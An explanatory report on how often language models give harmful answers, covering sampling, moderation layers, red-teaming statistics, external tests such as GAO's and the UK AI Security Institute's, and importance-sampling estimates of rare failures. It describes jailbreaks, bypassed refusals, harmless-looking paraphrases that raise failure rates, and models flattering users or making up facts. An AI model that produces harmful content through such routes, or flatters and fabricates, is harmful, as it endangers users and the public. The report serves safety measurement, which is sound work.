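# Predicting Harmful Behaviour in Language Models and the Limits of Content Moderation

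## How language models produce harmful answers and how they are moderated

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. People use these models through chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through other companies' software. Most answers are harmless, but some contain slurs, threats, help with a crime or encouragement to self-harm, and the companies that run the models try to keep such answers from reaching anyone. This work is called content moderation, a term from social media, where moderators deal with posts that users have already written. A language model generates an answer only when someone asks for it, so before release a developer can only test the model on a limited collection of requests, the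 evaluation set, and infer from the results how it will behave in deployment, when the public uses it.

### Sampling

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting the model's operator picks. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

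Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model's answer to a dubious request starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so "Sure" comes up about once in 82 draws. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the top-scoring token. Since every later token depends on the ones before it, a different first word can lead to a very different answer. The model can therefore refuse a request once and fully answer the same request the next time.

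In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how common this is in practice. Larsen put 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another language model served as the grader, the judge of whether an answer shows a given behaviour, and labelled each reply as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 tries. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

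Some of that variation comes from the grader. When two graders judged the same model's replies, one found changes on 32% of requests and the other on 27%. Even at temperature 0, where sampling is not random, 5 to 12% of requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to both hardware rounding differences and grader noise. At temperature 1 the range was 13 to 24%, so random sampling also adds variation. Instability also differed by topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed, and 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

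### The content policy

This report calls an answer harmful if it breaks the stated content policy of whoever runs or tests the model, so what counts as harmful depends on the policy. OpenAI's policy for its models' behaviour is the Model Spec, which its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes as a "written set of rules, values, and behavioral expectations".

*Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, gives an example about shoplifting. When a user asks for tips on getting away with it, the ideal response is a refusal. When a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the ideal response is a list of common ones. The same list would break the policy in the first conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but classed this as human misuse, to be dealt with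 through action against the user's account, rather than as misbehaviour by the model.

A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), turned the example into a general rule that the model should refuse once a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and help. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, on subjects including sexual content and eating disorders.

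A grader who sees only the answer therefore often cannot tell whether it is harmful. A failure rate also means little without the policy behind it, because an operator can raise or lower the rate by rewriting a rule without changing the model. Policies also partly describe how operators want their models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. One reason it gave was that real use includes many unusual situations that appear only at scale, and no training process can cover them all.

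### The path of one request

In a typical moderation system, the first safeguard against the would-be shoplifter's question is the model's training. The developer has taught the model to refuse requests of this sort, which makes it much more likely to sample a refusal but doesn't guarantee one.

A filter may check the question when it arrives. A filter is a program that examines a request or an answer and can block it, and it works separately from the model's own refusals. If the filter blocks the question, the model never produces an answer. Otherwise the model responds, most likely by declining. If it gives the tips anyway, a filter on the answer may block them before the user reads them. Both filters make mistakes, letting some harmful text through and blocking some harmless text.

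The last layer of moderation covers conversations and accounts, often after the user has received the answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the tools: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. Trained staff then review what these tools flag. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, since a message that looks innocent alone may look different in context. They can ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans accounts only in a very limited set of cases.

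Anyone can download an open model, such as the four in Larsen's experiment, and run it without filters or reviewers, which leaves its trained refusals as the only safeguard.

For this reason, the behaviour of the model alone and that of the whole system need to be measured separately. The two can differ widely, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. This one covers an image model, but the layers are the same.) OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to produce forbidden ones. The model alone broke the policy in 685 cases, or 22.0%. The filters on prompts and images together caught 658 of those, which left 27, or 0.9% of all the images.

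OpenAI ran the same prompts through a second mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. In this mode, 6.7% of 6,944 images broke the policy. The filters caught 87.5% of these, compared with 96.1% in the first mode, perhaps because the violations were less blatant. Overall, 0.8% of the images broke the policy and got past the filters. This is almost the same as in the first mode, even though the model broke the policy three times as often there. The final figures therefore don't show how differently the model behaved in the two modes, a difference that would affect users if a filter failed or an operator switched it off.

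Published figures on harmful answers often describe only the model, without the filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company ran its main content-safety tests without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour was acceptable. The company built those tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The rates are useful for comparing models on difficult cases, but they don't measure a user's chance of receiving a harmful answer, which also depends on the filters and on what people ask.

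### Three questions in the word "predictable"

Whether a developer can predict harmful answers depends on what they are trying to predict: which requests will get a harmful answer, how often harmful answers will occur across all use, or what new kinds of failure will appear, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

Forecasting how often a model will misbehave may not help a developer predict which requests will trigger the misbehaviour or discover new kinds of it. A developer could correctly forecast that 10 in every 100,000 answers will break a certain rule and still be unable to identify a single request that will do it. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because models sample their answers, so even a request known to trigger a failure does so only part of the time. Forecasting frequency also requires a defined behaviour to count and a grader that recognises it, so it cannot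 cover kinds of failure that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports frequency forecasts for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and a separate search for unknown ones.

The question goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They argued that a large model's overall performance is highly predictable, but that its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs cannot be predicted in the same way. The standard measure of overall performance is the loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss follows scaling laws, falling as a power of the computing power, the data and the size of the model, so that each tenfold increase cuts it by about the same proportion.

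Arithmetic was the clearest case Ganguli and colleagues gave of a capability that improves abruptly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Any one skill accounts for only a small part of a model's loss, which is its average prediction error, so the skill can improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day.

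They argued that a model accepts inputs on any subject, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. For example, they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task that nobody had built them for and that many people think no program should do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias, wrongly predicting reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Outputs can also be unexpected, even when the request is fixed. When they asked an assistant for something offensive, it listed offensive things other AI systems had done and got some of the details wrong.

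One result in the same paper fits the thesis less well. The average toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with model size. This was a hint, as early as 2022, that the frequency of a known harm might be predictable even where individual harmful answers were not.

This was the view in 2022, and part of it concerned what can be known before a model is trained. A developer deciding on a release has the finished model and can test its arithmetic directly, so jumps in known skills are less of an obstacle. Requests and answers are still open-ended, though, and more people now make requests. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Businesses that build on the models add more traffic, which OpenAI put at more than 15 billion tokens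 a minute earlier in the year.

At that scale, even rare failures happen often. If each of the 1.2 billion users got only one answer a week, which is far too low an estimate, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen 1,200 times a week. That would be a nuisance if the failures were rude replies, but a single usable set of instructions for a weapon could be a disaster. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers would still happen about 120 times a week, and a developer who tested the model on a million representative conversations before release would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing it even once.

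## What red-teaming finds and what it cannot measure

Representative samples seldom include rare failures, so developers also red-team their models before release. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for requests that make a model misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Governments, security companies and campaign groups also red-team finished products.

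### How testers attack a model

Human red-teamers may be crowdworkers, specialists in a field such as biology, or people who work for the developer. They pick a kind of answer the model should refuse to give, write a request to try to get it, read the reply and try again. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the requests. It can send thousands in the time a person needs for a few, and a developer can rerun it on every new version of the model. However, it mostly finds the kinds of failure its makers had in mind, while a person may stumble on others.

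The attacker, an independent reviewer or a grader model then has to judge which attempts succeeded. The result depends partly on which of them judges, as it did with Larsen's two graders, and partly on what counts as success. If a model agrees to give dangerous instructions but gets them wrong, a grader looking for compliance will record a success, but an expert checking the chemistry will not.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another paper by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known early exercise. In it, 324 crowdworkers talked with an assistant, tried to make it say something bad and rated their own success on a five-point scale. They produced 38,961 attacks, most of which came from a small minority of the workers. When reviewers later read some of the transcripts, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

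The assistants came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four versions. One was a plain language model, and another was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the third version, the model wrote 16 candidate answers and a second model picked the least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This last version became harder to attack as it grew, while size made little difference to the other three. The version that picked from 16 candidates was the hardest to attack at any size, but often because it gave evasive answers, which are less useful to people with legitimate questions.

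### The attack success rate

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the model to misbehave. These rates vary widely. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the network company Cisco had tested 15 models from five developers on questions about biological weapons and found success rates from 8% to 88%.

Testers choose requests on which they think the model might fail, so an attack success rate measures how often the model fails on those requests, not how often people send them. Nobody would take an 88% attack success rate to mean that 88% of a model's everyday answers are about biological weapons, but the mistake is easier to make with less extreme figures.

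Suppose attacks of a certain kind succeed 40% of the time. If one real request in 10,000 is such an attack, they cause 40 harmful answers per million requests. If one in 100 is, they cause 4,000. Red-teaming can measure the 40% success rate but not the attacks' share of real traffic, which in this example changes the number of harmful answers a hundredfold.

The attack success rate can also mislead when a developer uses it to compare two versions of a model. Developers often build test sets from requests that have already caused failures. If each of 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer, about 100 of them will do so on the first run. If the developer keeps those 100 as a test set and runs the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 10. The rate falls from 100% to 10% although the model has not changed. A new version that scores 10% on this set is therefore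 no better than the old one.

Success also rises with the number of attempts, so two rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number.

### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a tester finds no failures at all. The failure rate could still be above zero, and there is a simple way to work out how far above. If a model fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all N tests is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

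p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If N independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of N such tests. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the model could still fail up to 3,000 times per million similar requests. The true figure may be much lower, even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to tell. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and lowering it to one in ten million takes about 30 million. One failure in N tests raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

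The formula assumes independent tests, and red-team tests rarely are. A tester who sends 50 requests 20 times each has run 1,000 tests, but answers to the same request tend to be similar, as they were for most requests in Larsen's experiment. If the model almost always responds to each request in the same way, the 1,000 tests provide little more information than 50 would, and the bound is closer to 3/50, or 6%. The same problem arises when a few crowdworkers write most of the attacks and each has a favourite approach.

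The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If the system later receives different requests, which is called distribution shift, the bound can be wrong by any amount. Suppose that 1,000 clean tests cover the kinds of request that make up 99% of real traffic. The remaining 1% is of a kind nobody tested, and the model fails on half of it. This alone causes 5,000 failures per million requests, above the calculated maximum of 3,000. More tests of the kinds already covered would lower the calculated bound without preventing any of these failures.

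Distribution shift can also work in the developer's favour. If the test requests are much harder than real ones, a clean result probably means that the failure rate in ordinary use is well below 3/N. But some members of the public push a model harder than its testers did, and they may cause the worst failures.

### Recent tests from outside the companies

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, investigators consulted experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They then randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

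All four platforms produced information that an attacker could use, including specific targets and methods, in less than 12 hours each. Each platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time with well-known techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were viable. This is a stricter standard than most red-teaming applies, because it tests whether the answer would help an attacker as well as whether the model complied. The information was not new, but GAO concluded that the platforms could turn it into a viable plan within hours rather than weeks or months.

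GAO's investigators obtained an attack plan from each of the four platforms, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that they ran the experiment only once on each. One success is enough to show that a platform could be made to produce such a plan. But by the same kind of reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one try is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. GAO also withheld which platform had produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the four. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

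One of the four, Claude, had done better in a test a few months earlier. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test 10 chatbots, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the 10 were willing to help across the 18 scenarios, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude still gave GAO an attack plan. The two results are compatible, since a model that refuses most simulated teenagers may still help an investigator who has hours to spend and knows the common ways around its safeguards. Anthropic may also have changed the model between the two tests.

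CCDH's more recent study, *Safety Not Found*, came out in November 2026 and tested the protections for children that OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple bypasses. In one case ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. It also almost never sent parents the promised notices.

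CCDH chose the prompts and judged the answers itself, and it says its research is helping the state of Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Both facts are reasons for caution with the percentages, though they don't make the farewell letter less alarming. The rate rose from 41% to 82% on the same product because the researchers approached it differently, which shows that an attack success rate depends heavily on how a model is tested.

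The group had run a similar study the year before. Education Week (2025) reports that the researchers used 20 fixed prompts for each simulated teenager and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, or 53%. That study tested GPT-4o, an older model, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Without the same prompts and the same standard of harm in both years, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 53% to 41% comes from the model.

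A before-and-after test by a single team gets closer to answering that question. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the charity Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some got worse in the new mode. As long as the testers keep their prompts and grading constant, this design can show whether a product improved, although neither test's failure rate measures how often failures occur in real use.

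### Measuring the effort instead

If testers can eventually get past almost any model's safeguards, it may be more useful to ask how long that takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards this way. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers, looks for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is wording meant to get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests.

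The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. This took an expert 10 minutes with one system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer still with the later system. Both jailbreaks involved requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Once found, they worked about equally well, so their success rates would not have shown the improvement.

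Two systems are too few to establish a general trend, and the institute found much less progress elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that breaking a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for the model's security would hide this gap. In 2026, according to The Decoder, the institute's researchers needed 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is close to the earlier 7 hours and doesn't continue the rise, but the subject is different, so the figure can't show whether safeguards have got better or worse.

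The UK AI Security Institute also found that more capable models are only slightly harder to attack. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks (R² = 0.097). This is compatible with the 2022 finding by Ganguli and colleagues that models trained on human feedback became more resistant as they grew. That study compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way, whereas the institute compared products from many companies. The institute concluded that the effort a developer puts into safeguards matters more than how capable the model is.

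Attackers' costs can also be measured in dollars. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that FAR.AI did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the institute had broken every system it tried up to late 2025, these two failed attempts may reflect real progress, or FAR.AI may have needed to spend more time or money.

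An effort figure is easier to interpret than a success rate because it describes how much work an attacker must do. But it is still an estimate from a small number of skilled people. Another expert might have found an attack much sooner, and once someone publishes a working attack, others need very little time to use it. The UK AI Security Institute adds that compliance may not indicate risk, because its measure does not capture whether the model's information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

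### Is red-teaming evidence of safety?

Companies often cite red-teaming as evidence that a model is safe to release. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, questioned whether it can support that conclusion. They reviewed industry red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement about what the term covers. The purposes of the exercises varied and were often vague. The exercises also differed in whether they tested a model or a whole product, who the attackers were, what resources they had, and what was done with the results. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming can be valuable, but argued that offering it as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

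The later tests give this criticism some support. One product scored 41% or 82% depending on the prompts, and one model resisted attacks for 5 hours or 10 minutes depending on the subject, so readers learn almost nothing when a company says only that it has red-teamed its model. A company could also get a reassuring result by hiring weak attackers or stopping early, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

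Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it finds severe failures that representative samples miss. Suppose that one conversation in ten million comes from someone who seriously wants help with a weapon and knows how to get round the safeguards. A sample of 100,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a red-teamer can play that person on the first day. GAO needed less than 12 hours per platform to obtain plans that, in the wrong hands, could have killed many people, and a survey of typical traffic would probably not have found them so quickly. A developer who knows about a failure can also try to fix it, even if nobody knows how often it would have occurred.

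This reply is a convincing defence of red-teaming as a search method, but it doesn't address Feffer and colleagues' objection to using it as a guarantee. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible. If the attackers find no failure, one may still exist, and the value of their result as evidence depends on how skilled they were, how much time they had and how hard they tried. A developer who wants outsiders to give weight to a clean result therefore has to disclose who the attackers were, how long they worked, what access they had and what they counted as success.

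The developer also has to let someone test the fixes. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

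## The chance that a single request gets a harmful answer

Red-teaming can show that a model sometimes answers a request harmfully, but it rarely shows how often, because most testers send each request only a few times. Models sample their answers, so each request has a definite probability of getting a harmful one. Researchers can now estimate this probability even when it is too small to show up in an ordinary test.

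### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Let P(x | c) be the probability that the model answers request c with the exact text x, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in x. Let h(x, c) be the grader's verdict, 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all the answers that the grader would flag:

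p = Σ P(x | c) · h(x, c), where the sum covers every possible answer x

The value of p depends on the model, the sampling settings, the grader and the exact wording of the request.

If people send the request n times, the expected number of harmful answers is np. As in the rule of three, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

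Suppose the chance p that a request gets a harmful answer is one in a million, and people send the request a million times. The expected number of harmful answers is 1, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%. There is about a 37% chance of none, 37% of exactly one and 26% of two or more.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the main study of this subject, has a footnote that equates the chance of at least one harmful answer with np, the expected number of harmful answers, which is 1 in its example. The two are approximately equal only when np is small. If np is 0.01, for instance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.995%. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the model in the footnote's example would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

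The formula also applies to one user who keeps trying. If p is 1 in 1,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 693 attempts give an even chance of success. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier studies, including Larsen's, for describing how unstable refusals are without working out how many incidents to expect at realistic volumes of use.

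All this assumes the answers are independent, which is reasonable if each comes from a new conversation with the same model and settings. The obvious way to measure p is then to send the same request many times.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, and used no jailbreaks. Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each one once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A grader model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

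| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, answered one request harmfully when each request was tried once, and 56 requests harmfully at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B refuses to explain how to make a fake passport on one try but lists general steps "for educational purposes" on another.

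The right-hand column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that most of its answers were harmful. If each of those requests had drawn exactly one harmful answer, only 0.0074% of the model's answers would have been harmful. The true figure must be higher, since some requests drew many harmful answers, but the table doesn't show how much higher.

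The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed. In an invented example, model A always gives harmful answers to 2 requests out of 100 and never to the other 98, while model B gives a harmful answer to any of the 100 requests once in 1,000 tries on average. If people send each request once, A is less safe, because it gives 2 harmful answers and B gives 0.1 on average. If someone sends each request 10,000 times, B is less safe, because it will almost certainly give at least one harmful answer to every request, while A will still give them to only 2.

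The grader's mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests will get at least one false alarm, even if the model never misbehaves. Angell and colleagues' grader can't be that unreliable on ordinary refusals, because it flagged none of the 10,000 answers to 82% of the requests they put to Olmo-3-7B. It may make more mistakes on the half-refusals and rambling answers that other models produce.

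*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a crude grader can inflate the success rate when each request is sampled many times. The experiment sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests. Under a check for common refusal phrases, all 50 requests counted as successes because each had at least one answer without such a phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Other graders gave sharply different success rates for the same answers.

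Part of the rise in the table comes from temperature, since the single answers were generated at temperature 0 and the 10,000 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 there is no random sampling, so a request that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time in normal use may look safe. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue that tests at temperature 0 systematically understate rare failures, but Larsen recommends that setting for safety-critical products because answers vary least there. These positions are compatible, because an operator who runs a product at temperature 0 avoids most of the rare answers, while a developer who tests at 0 and releases at 1 will miss them.

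Repeating each request a few times helps detect only the more common failures. Larsen found that a single test misclassified 7.6% of requests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that three or fewer samples can't establish that a model is free of failures, even at conservative settings, and that every model tested failed some of the time.

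### Importance sampling

Direct sampling quickly becomes impractical as the probability p of a harmful answer falls. Measuring p for a single request with a standard error of 10% of its true value takes about 100/p answers, which is a million answers if p is 1 in 10,000 and 100 million if p is 1 in a million.

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, reduces the cost by drawing the answers from a different distribution, one in which harmful answers are common, and then correcting for the difference. For a language model it works as follows:

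1. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which produces text x with probability Q(x | c).
2. They sample k answers from the unsafe version, and the grader marks each one as harmful or not.
3. For each harmful answer, they compute the likelihood ratio P(x | c) / Q(x | c), which is how likely the original model was to write that exact text compared with the unsafe version.
4. They add up these ratios and divide by k, the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

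As a formula, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ, c) · P(xᵢ | c) / Q(xᵢ | c), summed over the k sampled answers

If the unsafe version produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, weighting that answer by the ratio of 1/1,000 corrects for the difference. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

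Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a request: a refusal, with probability 0.9999, harmful answer A, with probability 0.00002, and harmful answer B, with probability 0.00008. The elicitation probability is 0.0001, and 100 direct samples have a 99% chance of showing nothing but refusals. An unsafe version refuses half the time and gives A and B a quarter of the time each. The ratio for A is 0.00002/0.25 = 0.00008, and for B it is 0.00008/0.25 = 0.00032. A typical 100 samples contain 25 of each, so the estimate is

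(25 × 0.00008 + 25 × 0.00032) / 100 = 0.0001

which is the right answer from a sample far too small for direct counting.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of unsafe version. Another version might also misbehave half the time but almost always give A, with B appearing only once in 1,000 answers. About 90% of the time, 100 samples from it would contain no B, and the estimate would be near 0.00002, five times too low. If one B appeared, its ratio of 0.08 would raise the estimate to about 0.0008, eight times too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that the sampled ratios can look stable even when the unsafe version is missing whole groups of harmful answers, so the researcher may not notice the error.

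Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by altering the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. To keep each unsafe version close to the original, they could blend the two versions' token probabilities, or use the unsafe version only for the opening of an answer and let the original write the rest. Tokens written by the original have a ratio of 1, so with the second method only the opening affects the correction. The team chose the best combination for each model by testing candidates on a tenth of the requests.

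The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, on a small set of leading but innocent questions. It saved more samples when the fault was rarer.

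Yang and colleagues point out, however, that the direct estimates Angell and colleagues used as a reference stop at 1 in 10,000, the smallest non-zero estimate possible with 10,000 samples. The method also produced estimates as low as 1 in 200 billion, which are far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples.

### Innocent rewordings

With a more efficient method, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok 3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get round the models' safeguards. Grok 3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biosecurity, which left 309. The paraphrases generally meant the same as the originals, but the elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude.

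One request asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases. The estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 2 in 10,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The highest of 25 estimates is often too high by chance. Angell and colleagues checked for this by sampling directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear after fewer tries. The very low estimates for the original wording are less certain. But even if Llama-3.1-8B's true probability of giving a harmful answer to the original wording were 3 in 10,000, over 2,000 times the estimate, the paraphrase would still be more than 900 times as likely to get one.

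Testing only one wording per request is a serious problem because a user who wants the same thing will probably phrase it differently. A developer who finds no harmful answers in 10,000 samples of one wording has learned only about that wording. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among requests they had not tested, which requires a further assumption about how risk varies between requests.

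### Rarer events and cheaper estimates

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a narrower version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fixed the output and varied the input, estimating how often a random input would make a very small model, with one to four layers, produce a particular token at temperature 0. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then tested the estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only 65,536 runs.

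Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. This was less accurate, though still better than direct sampling, and they thought it worth pursuing because it doesn't require anyone to find an example of the failure. They compared the problem to a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They acknowledged that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since an operator worried about one could filter it out. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addressed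 the same single-token problem with a method that searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs.

Other researchers have studied whole answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed techniques that physicists use to study rare molecular events. They used these techniques to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never found one.

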